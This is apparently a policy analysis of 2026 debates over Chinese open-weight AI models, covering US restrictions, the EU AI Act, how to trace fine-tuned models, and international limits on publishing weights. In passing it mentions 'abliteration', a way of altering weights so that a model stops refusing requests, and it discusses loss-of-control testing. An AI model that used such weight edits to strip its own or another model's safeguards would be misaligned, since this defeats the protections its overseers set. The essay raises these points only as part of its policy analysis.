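On July 24 a group of companies published an open letter against restrictions on open models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) records that it had 25 signatories at first and 235 by August 2. In the version with more signatories, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the companies argue that open models lower costs, let customers control their own data and help defenders against hackers. They concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse" but reject prohibition as the answer. Instead they ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions".

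The letter never mentions China, so a company could agree with all of it and still favour restrictions on Chinese models in particular. However, the letter's timing left little doubt about its purpose.

Anthropic did not sign. Forlini reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ban protectionist and ineffective, and said he was more concerned with limiting chip exports, preventing distillation and testing all models, open and closed. He also disputed the claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

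After the outcry, the administration concentrated on making American models more competitive. In November it was considering a milder measure, according to Reuters, and officials had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The officials hoped to discourage use of these models without new restrictions that would anger the industry or Beijing. Airbnb said that it runs overwhelmingly on American models and uses a limited number of Chinese ones through American providers.

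### The chairmen's report

On November 20 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think the models will be harder to remove, because companies can rename them and build them into other products.

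The evidence the chairmen gathered supports this comparison better on tracing the models than on the difficulty of replacing them. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb's Chinese models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which is part of a larger system, could take six months, but said it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. A phone company can't replace its radio masts that quickly.

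According to public reports, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks in late September and early October with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, criminals have begun to do serious damage with Chinese models. Banning American companies from using these models wouldn't have prevented the attack, because a criminal can download the weights anywhere.

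Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports 12 recommendations, including an American programme to develop open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairmen also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product and where they came from.

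The Business Software Alliance, a software industry trade group, responded within two weeks. On December 2 it urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026). The group argued that businesses in many industries benefit from these models, partly through lower AI costs.

### Who stood to gain

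| Position | Main supporters | Who would gain commercially |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict Chinese open models | Security officials and, according to the *New York Times*, OpenAI and Anthropic | Developers of closed models, which would face fewer cheap rivals |
| Avoid restrictions on open models | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other signatories of the July letter | Chip makers, cloud companies and businesses that build on other developers' models |
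| Keep Chinese models out of sensitive work and fund American ones | The two House chairmen | American developers of open models, such as Arcee and Nvidia |
| Preserve access to open models | The Business Software Alliance | Software companies, through lower costs |

The closed developers' position is the hardest to establish. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public, so they had good reason to protect their prices. But Amodei publicly opposed a ban, and OpenAI later joined the letter, though it was not among the first 25 signatories. Companies' public positions can differ from what they lobby for in private. The newspaper relied largely on current and former officials and industry figures, some of whom may have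 had their own interests.

Some signatories had more direct interests than the letter suggests. DoorDash and SpaceX both signed it, and SpaceX now owns Anysphere, which makes a coding product built on a Chinese model. Arcee also signed, although it would probably gain customers if the US government banned Chinese models. It might fear that restrictions on foreign open models would later extend to its own.

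### What has become law

No general restriction on Chinese open models appears to have become law by early December. Reuters wrote on November 18 that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies over the issue. In September, a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was advancing in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026), but it has apparently not passed.

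Governments can take narrower measures. The defence law signed in December 2025 requires the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems, and American security agencies published a warning about Chinese developers in September 2026. The warning resembles one of the ideas officials dropped a year earlier, but it doesn't require any company to change its models.

Some critics of a ban want the same safety rules for models from every country. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring any model to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers before companies may offer it in the United States. Officials could test a foreign open model without its developer's help, as they already have with Kimi K3. If the model failed, they could keep it off American clouds, but they would still have trouble controlling private copies.

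### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, but exempts developers of open models from some of them. A model qualifies as open if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and its developer publishes the weights along with information about its design and use.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning its abilities are advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission and can try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also decide, based on a model's abilities, that it poses systemic risk even though it is below the threshold.

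| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of the training data and follow a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

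DeepSeek's R1 illustrates where the threshold lies. A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is six times the number of weights the model uses for each token, times the number of training tokens. V3, the model behind R1, uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

The extra training that turned V3 into R1 took only about a twentieth as many chip-hours as training V3, so R1 is at roughly a third of the threshold and probably keeps the exemption. Kimi K3 is much more likely to exceed the threshold because it has over four times as many weights, though that depends on how many of them it uses at once and how much text Moonshot trained it on. K3 might lose the exemption even if it is below the threshold, because its licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement, and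 in its guidelines the Commission doesn't accept a licence as open if some commercial users need one.

The Act applies to a developer with no European office if it offers its model in the EU, and making the model available for public download counts as offering it. The duties began in August 2025 for new models. Developers of models released before then, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

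Collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would be difficult, and withdrawing a model wouldn't delete copies people have already downloaded. The Commission has more influence over developers that want European customers for their hosted services. In January 2025, DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights.

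Under the guidelines, if a foreign developer explicitly excludes Europe, a European company that builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe takes over the developer's duties. Regulators can then enforce those duties against a company within their jurisdiction, provided they can find out which model is in the product.

### Testing a ban on one company

Suppose Congress bans American companies from using Chinese models. An American insurer has already downloaded one of Alibaba's Qwen models, fine-tuned it to assess claims and given it a new name. It runs the model on its own servers, and only its employees use it.

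| Where a regulator could look | What it might find | Why it might find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | A fee to Alibaba | The weights are free |
| Internet traffic | Data going to China | The model runs entirely on the insurer's servers |
| A hosting site's records | The insurer's download | The insurer used a foreign site or got the model from another company |
| A cloud company's records | A Chinese model on rented machines | The insurer owns its machines |
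| The model's answers | Habits typical of Qwen, such as censored topics | Outsiders can't question it, and fine-tuning may have changed its habits |
| The weights | A close match with Qwen's | Investigators need a reason to demand access |

The committees' findings suggest that the first two checks would often fail. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had paid no Chinese developer, and the committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

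Even when a model is sold publicly, buyers may not know which base model it was built on. Anysphere built Composer 2, its main coding model, on a base model from Moonshot and sold it under its own name. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the base model. The insurer's model would be harder to discover because nobody outside the company could examine it.

Comparing the weights would give investigators the best evidence. Fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly, so the insurer's weights would be much closer to Qwen's than to those of a model trained from scratch. An insurer that wanted to hide the connection could distil Qwen into a new model with different weights, but that would cost more and might work less well.

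Congress would also have to decide when an altered model stops being Chinese. A ban on every descendant would include many of the large American open models published in 2026, while companies could escape a ban on only unaltered models with an hour of fine-tuning. The European guidelines offer a possible compromise, under which a company that alters a model generally becomes responsible for it after using more than a third as many calculations as the original's training took. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the threshold is 10²⁴, far more than most fine-tuning requires. This rule determines who has to do the paperwork, but a model altered that much can still keep censorship or other flaws from the original.

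The ban would work better if companies had to declare which models they use. Under the False Claims Act, a federal contractor that falsely certified that it used no Chinese models could owe three times the government's losses, and an employee who reported the fraud could receive a share. Most large companies would probably comply, and a bill of materials would help those that don't know which models their suppliers have used. A ban enforced this way could make American businesses less dependent on Chinese developers, but it would do almost nothing to prevent the cyberattacks that officials were worried about in July, because criminals would not sign such a declaration.

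## Can states agree on limits when weights are public?

Criminals can download a model published in any country, so governments would need to limit dangerous releases together. In 2026 they agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other about serious incidents, but none of the year's main agreements appears to limit the publication of weights.

### Why one publisher is enough

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, score 100, 92 and 85 on a test of some dangerous ability, and each gains 2 points a month. If all three publish their best models, anyone can download one that scores 100. If only A withholds its weights, the best public model scores 92. B will reach 100 in four months, so A's restraint delays public access to that level by four months.

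| Who withholds weights | Best public model now | Delay before the public gets a model that scores 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | None |
| Only A | 92 | 4 months |
| Only B and C | 100 | None |
| Only A and B | 85 | 7.5 months |
| All three | An older model | Until one of them publishes or a fourth developer catches up |

A limit on published models lasts only if the agreement includes every developer near the top and adds others as they catch up. If governments agree that nobody may publish a model that scores above 95, B reaches the limit in six weeks and C in five months. An agreement that binds only A and B therefore works for five months. If a fourth developer stands at 75, also binding C extends that to ten months.

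Withholding could have a somewhat larger effect than this, because developers learn from each other's releases. If it slowed B to 1.5 points a month, B would need more than five months to reach 100. But B might keep up its pace by distilling A's hosted model.

When some developers agree to stop publishing open models, those that refuse benefit. If the leading developer stops, the runner-up will have the best open model in the world, and users who want one will switch to it. Even well-meaning developers can undermine a limit by mistake. If ten developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 40%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

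For now, nearly all the developers close to the frontier are American or Chinese, so an agreement between those two governments would cover most of the danger. It would cover less as training gets cheaper and developers elsewhere catch up.

### What governments could promise, and what others could check

A developer can't publish weights secretly, because strangers have to be able to find and download them. This makes a breach of an agreement not to publish easier to detect than the hidden weapons that arms inspectors usually have to look for. Other governments would probably notice the breach within hours, but by then they couldn't undo it, so they need promises they can check before publication as well as after.

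States could promise to run the same safety tests on every frontier model before publishing it. At Shanghai's AI conference in July, several Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues, without being asked, that they would support an international testing standard like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Foreign testers would need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release, but any government can repeat the tests once the weights are published, so a developer that lied about its results would risk exposure.

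It is also unclear who would run the tests in China. Graylin and colleagues consider the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the country's most capable tester, but it also builds its own models. The researchers found little public evidence that it could demand access to other developers' models before release.

Governments could also agree on common red lines for publication. Checking whether a model crosses one is harder than checking whether a developer ran a test, because a test result depends on how hard the testers try and on the software around the model. A safety margin would help, but governments might argue over its size. In biology, they may not want to share the tests, since a good set of questions could show an attacker what matters.

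China's willingness to agree would depend partly on which dangers the limits addressed. In July, Graylin and colleagues judged that proposals about losing control of AI were unlikely to gain support there, but that proposals about criminals using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had a better chance. Xi has since called publicly for keeping the technology under human control. Criminal misuse still seems the easier place to start, and publishing weights increases that danger most directly.

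A promise to report dangerous findings would be the hardest to verify. A government that hears nothing can't tell whether the other side found nothing or kept quiet. Intelligence agencies also have a reason to conceal software flaws they want to exploit. Still, a warning can protect both countries when their banks run the same software, so governments may sometimes report findings even when nobody could catch them staying silent.

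Graylin and colleagues describe a proposal to model such cooperation on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and rules for avoiding collisions without limiting the size of either fleet. For AI, the two countries would need common definitions of an incident, a standard form for reports and a threshold for urgent ones, but they would not have to adopt each other's laws.

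A promise to delay publication is the easiest to check. Suppose governments require developers to wait six months between offering a model as a hosted service and publishing its weights. Both dates are public, so a violation is easy to see. In the example, if every developer waits, the best public model is A's from six months earlier, which scores 88 instead of 100. If B ignores the rule and publishes at once, the best public model scores 92, which reduces the agreement's effect by a third.

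A delay also costs a developer less than a ban, because the developer can sell hosted access in the meantime. The delay would help most against hacking, where defenders could use the six months to find and fix flaws. It would help much less in biology, where defences take longer to develop.

### How weapons exports differ

In 1987 seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime to restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. It has no inspectors, and each member decides on its own export licences. China never joined, and North Korea sold missiles to several countries.

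Those sales weakened the regime but did not make it useless, because North Korea had to build and ship every missile, and other countries could sometimes intercept the parts. A developer has to upload a model only once to make it available to everyone. One supplier outside an agreement therefore does much more damage to limits on weights than to limits on missiles, if its model is good enough. The missile regime's fixed threshold is still worth copying, because it stays at 300 kilometres even as missile ranges increase.

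### What the 2026 agreements contain

| Date in 2026 | Event | Main result | What it says about open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 13–15 | Trump visits Xi in Beijing | A plan for government talks on AI | No reported commitment |
| July 16 | 29 countries found the World AI Cooperation Organization | A permanent body in Shanghai | No mention in China's official summary |
| September 24 | Xi visits Trump in Washington | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | No reported commitment |
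| November 9 | Governments and companies sign the Paris Call | Promises on testing and reporting | Names both a risk and benefits |
| November 23–24 | UN Secretary-General António Guterres appeals for a global framework | A proposed one-year deadline | No mention in news reports |

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at their May summit, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In September they agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of what Trump calls "super intelligence", and on a channel for warning each other about incidents. Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff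 the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The channel would work better for closed models than for open ones, because a developer such as Z.ai may never learn that someone has used a downloaded copy of its model to attack a bank. The channel could still carry a warning about a flaw that a developer found before or after publishing the model.

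The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That could lead to the shared tests described above. But when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they disagreed publicly about going further. Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026), while Xi wanted the two countries to address security risks together (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Practical arrangements therefore look more likely than a treaty with binding limits.

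China supports open models, but it founded its new organisation without adding a clear commitment to them. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) summarises the organisation's aims as international cooperation, global governance and the safe, fair development of AI. Alex He found no explicit commitment to open-source models in the announcement of the organisation or the conference chair's statement either. He does, however, list support for an open-source ecosystem among the organisation's early priorities, along with training and cooperation centres for developing countries. The organisation could therefore spread open models widely without obliging China to publish its best ones.

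The Paris Call deals with open weights more directly. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. In the Call, developers acknowledge the risk from removing safeguards, including through "abliteration", a way of altering weights so that a model stops refusing requests. They want to address this risk while "preserving the benefits of open-weight development for research ...", but the text doesn't explain how to do both.

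Developers also promise to be able to shut down model operations "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies. The part on testing is more useful for open models. Signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to build a public collection of testing tools.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, considers the Paris Call too weak. The criticism seems fair, since the text sets no deadlines and no capability level at which a developer must withhold weights. The signatories that matter most for a limit on publication are also missing. The companies that signed include Mistral AI, which publishes weights, and Hugging Face, but no Chinese developer. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed.

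Guterres has asked for the most. At a summit in Barbados on November 23, he urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the UN Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and on how to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Such baselines could include a limit on published weights, but neither report mentions one. Governments also haven't yet defined a serious incident, so a year is very little time to develop a framework.

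### Who would bear the cost of limits

A country with no frontier developer gets the newest open models free, and a limit on publication would reduce that access. The limit can look like exclusion to such a country, especially if American and Chinese companies keep selling access to the withheld models. Beijing encourages this view. According to China Daily, China rejects "closed and exclusive development models" and technological monopolies.

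Developing countries care about access. Organisers received more than 1,500 submissions before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. According to Graylin and colleagues, most groups outside government ranked safety first, while governments prioritised building their own AI capabilities. Membership of the new organisations follows a similar divide. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that ten African countries helped found China's organisation, but Sierra Leone was the only African country to sign the Paris Call.

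The same countries can also suffer from a release they had no say in. For example, attackers can use Z.ai's GLM-5.3 against a hospital in Barbados that runs outdated software. A poor country may have fewer people to repair the damage than the country that earns money from the model.

Governments have seldom made this complaint about open models specifically, but participants at the Barbados summit came close. They wanted stronger institutions for dealing with AI risks, particularly in developing countries, and support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, also said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and a government can reasonably want this access as well as protection from AI risks.

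The complaint about exclusion is weaker if a limit covers only the newest dangerous abilities, because a ministry could still download a slightly older model to translate documents or write software. The complaint is stronger in cybersecurity, where withholding a model from attackers can also keep it from defenders. If every frontier model were restricted as Mythos Preview was, hospitals in poor countries could be among the last to find the security flaws in their own systems.

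### Exchanging access for restraint

Governments could try to meet both concerns by guaranteeing access to the strongest models in return for limits on publishing them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, contains a similar bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Many of these states complain that the nuclear powers have kept their weapons. Developing countries could make the same complaint if American and Chinese companies kept the strongest models to themselves.

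The guarantee would have to hold during a political dispute. Governments that remember the American order of June 2026 will value a downloaded model more than another government's promise of hosted access.

A partial answer comes from nuclear energy, where the IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply for political reasons. For AI, an international body could give hospitals, network defenders and researchers access to models whose weights are withheld. It could run the models on machines in several regions so that no single government could switch off the service. Participants in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, which could run such models, although they didn't propose the pools in exchange for restraint.

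Keeping the weights in only a few places would make a leak less likely. If 29 governments each held a copy, and each had a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 44%. With four regional centres, it would be about 8%. The centres would also need to monitor users and keep the safeguards switched on, so a ministry would have less privacy than with a downloaded model. For secret work, it could still use an older open model on its own machines.

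A larger problem is that most developing countries have no frontier model to withhold. The restraint would have to come mainly from China, whose companies publish the strongest open models, and giving other countries access wouldn't compensate those companies for lost customers. Beijing would also want something in return. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese contacts most often asked the US to remove Chinese firms from its blacklists. They suggest a trial in which Washington conditionally removes a few firms.

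Washington could put the firms back on the list if China broke its promise. That threat might deter a company from publishing, but it couldn't recover weights that others had already downloaded. Critics also argue that China would gain real technology in return for goodwill. A better exchange would tie each removal from the list to something Americans could check, such as a six-month delay before publication. Such a deal became less likely when the two governments kept chip export controls out of their September talks, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Some of the Chinese contacts also doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

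### Can open models help states check one another?

Supporters of openness can argue that limits would remove a useful source of trust. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, British and American officials could test it themselves without relying on Chinese assurances. Chinese officials can't examine the weights of OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models. If the United States and China published the weights of all their models, each would know more about what the other's models could do, and might worry less about a sudden advance.

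But publishing one model doesn't prove that a country has no stronger one. China could publish Kimi K3 and keep a better military model secret, just as American companies have models they haven't released. Open weights also don't show how an army has fine-tuned its own copy. They are much better evidence about the danger from criminals, who will use the models everyone can download.

A limit on publication would remove this evidence for the most dangerous models unless governments replaced it. They could give each other's testers access to those models during the six-month delay, with the hosted safeguards switched off. Testers could then check whether a model crossed a red line while its developer could still withhold the weights. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would prepare both sides for this, but neither government has publicly offered the other access to its unreleased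 models.
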